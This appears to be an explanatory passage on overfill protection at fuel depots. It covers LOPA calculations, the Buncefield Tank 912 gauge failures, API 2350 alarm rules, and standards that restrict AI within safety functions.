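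To decide how reliable a trip must be, companies can use layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. The Buncefield investigation board wanted these calculations to use realistic figures for how reliable tank gauges are and how closely operators watch them. Its concern was justified, because a handwritten risk assessment for Tank 912 had counted the gauging system as a SIL 1 protective system, although it was the depot's ordinary means of control.

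The gauge's 14 known failures in a little over three months amount to about 50 a year. If one in 50 happens late in a fill and nobody notices, the trip has to act once a year. A trip that fails one time in ten would then allow an overfill every ten years, and one that fails one time in 100 would allow one every century. The SIL 1 range also applies only if a safety function has to act no more than about once a year. With a worse gauge, or an optimizer that ran tanks closer to their limits, the trip would have to act more often than that. The Health and Safety Executive's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* looked for good practice and weaknesses in how fuel sites did these studies.

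The American guide that Steel relied on, API 2350, sets alarm heights by the time staff need to stop the flow. Buncefield would have done well on that measure, since the high-high alarm should have sounded 1 hour and 46 minutes before the overflow. But the tank lacked an independent alarm. API 2350 calls for a high-high sensor separate from the gauge on its most fully instrumented category of tank.

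Standards for safety functions allow little use of learned software. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses AI inside a safety function and, separately, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. ENEOS Materials used the second arrangement at Yokkaichi.
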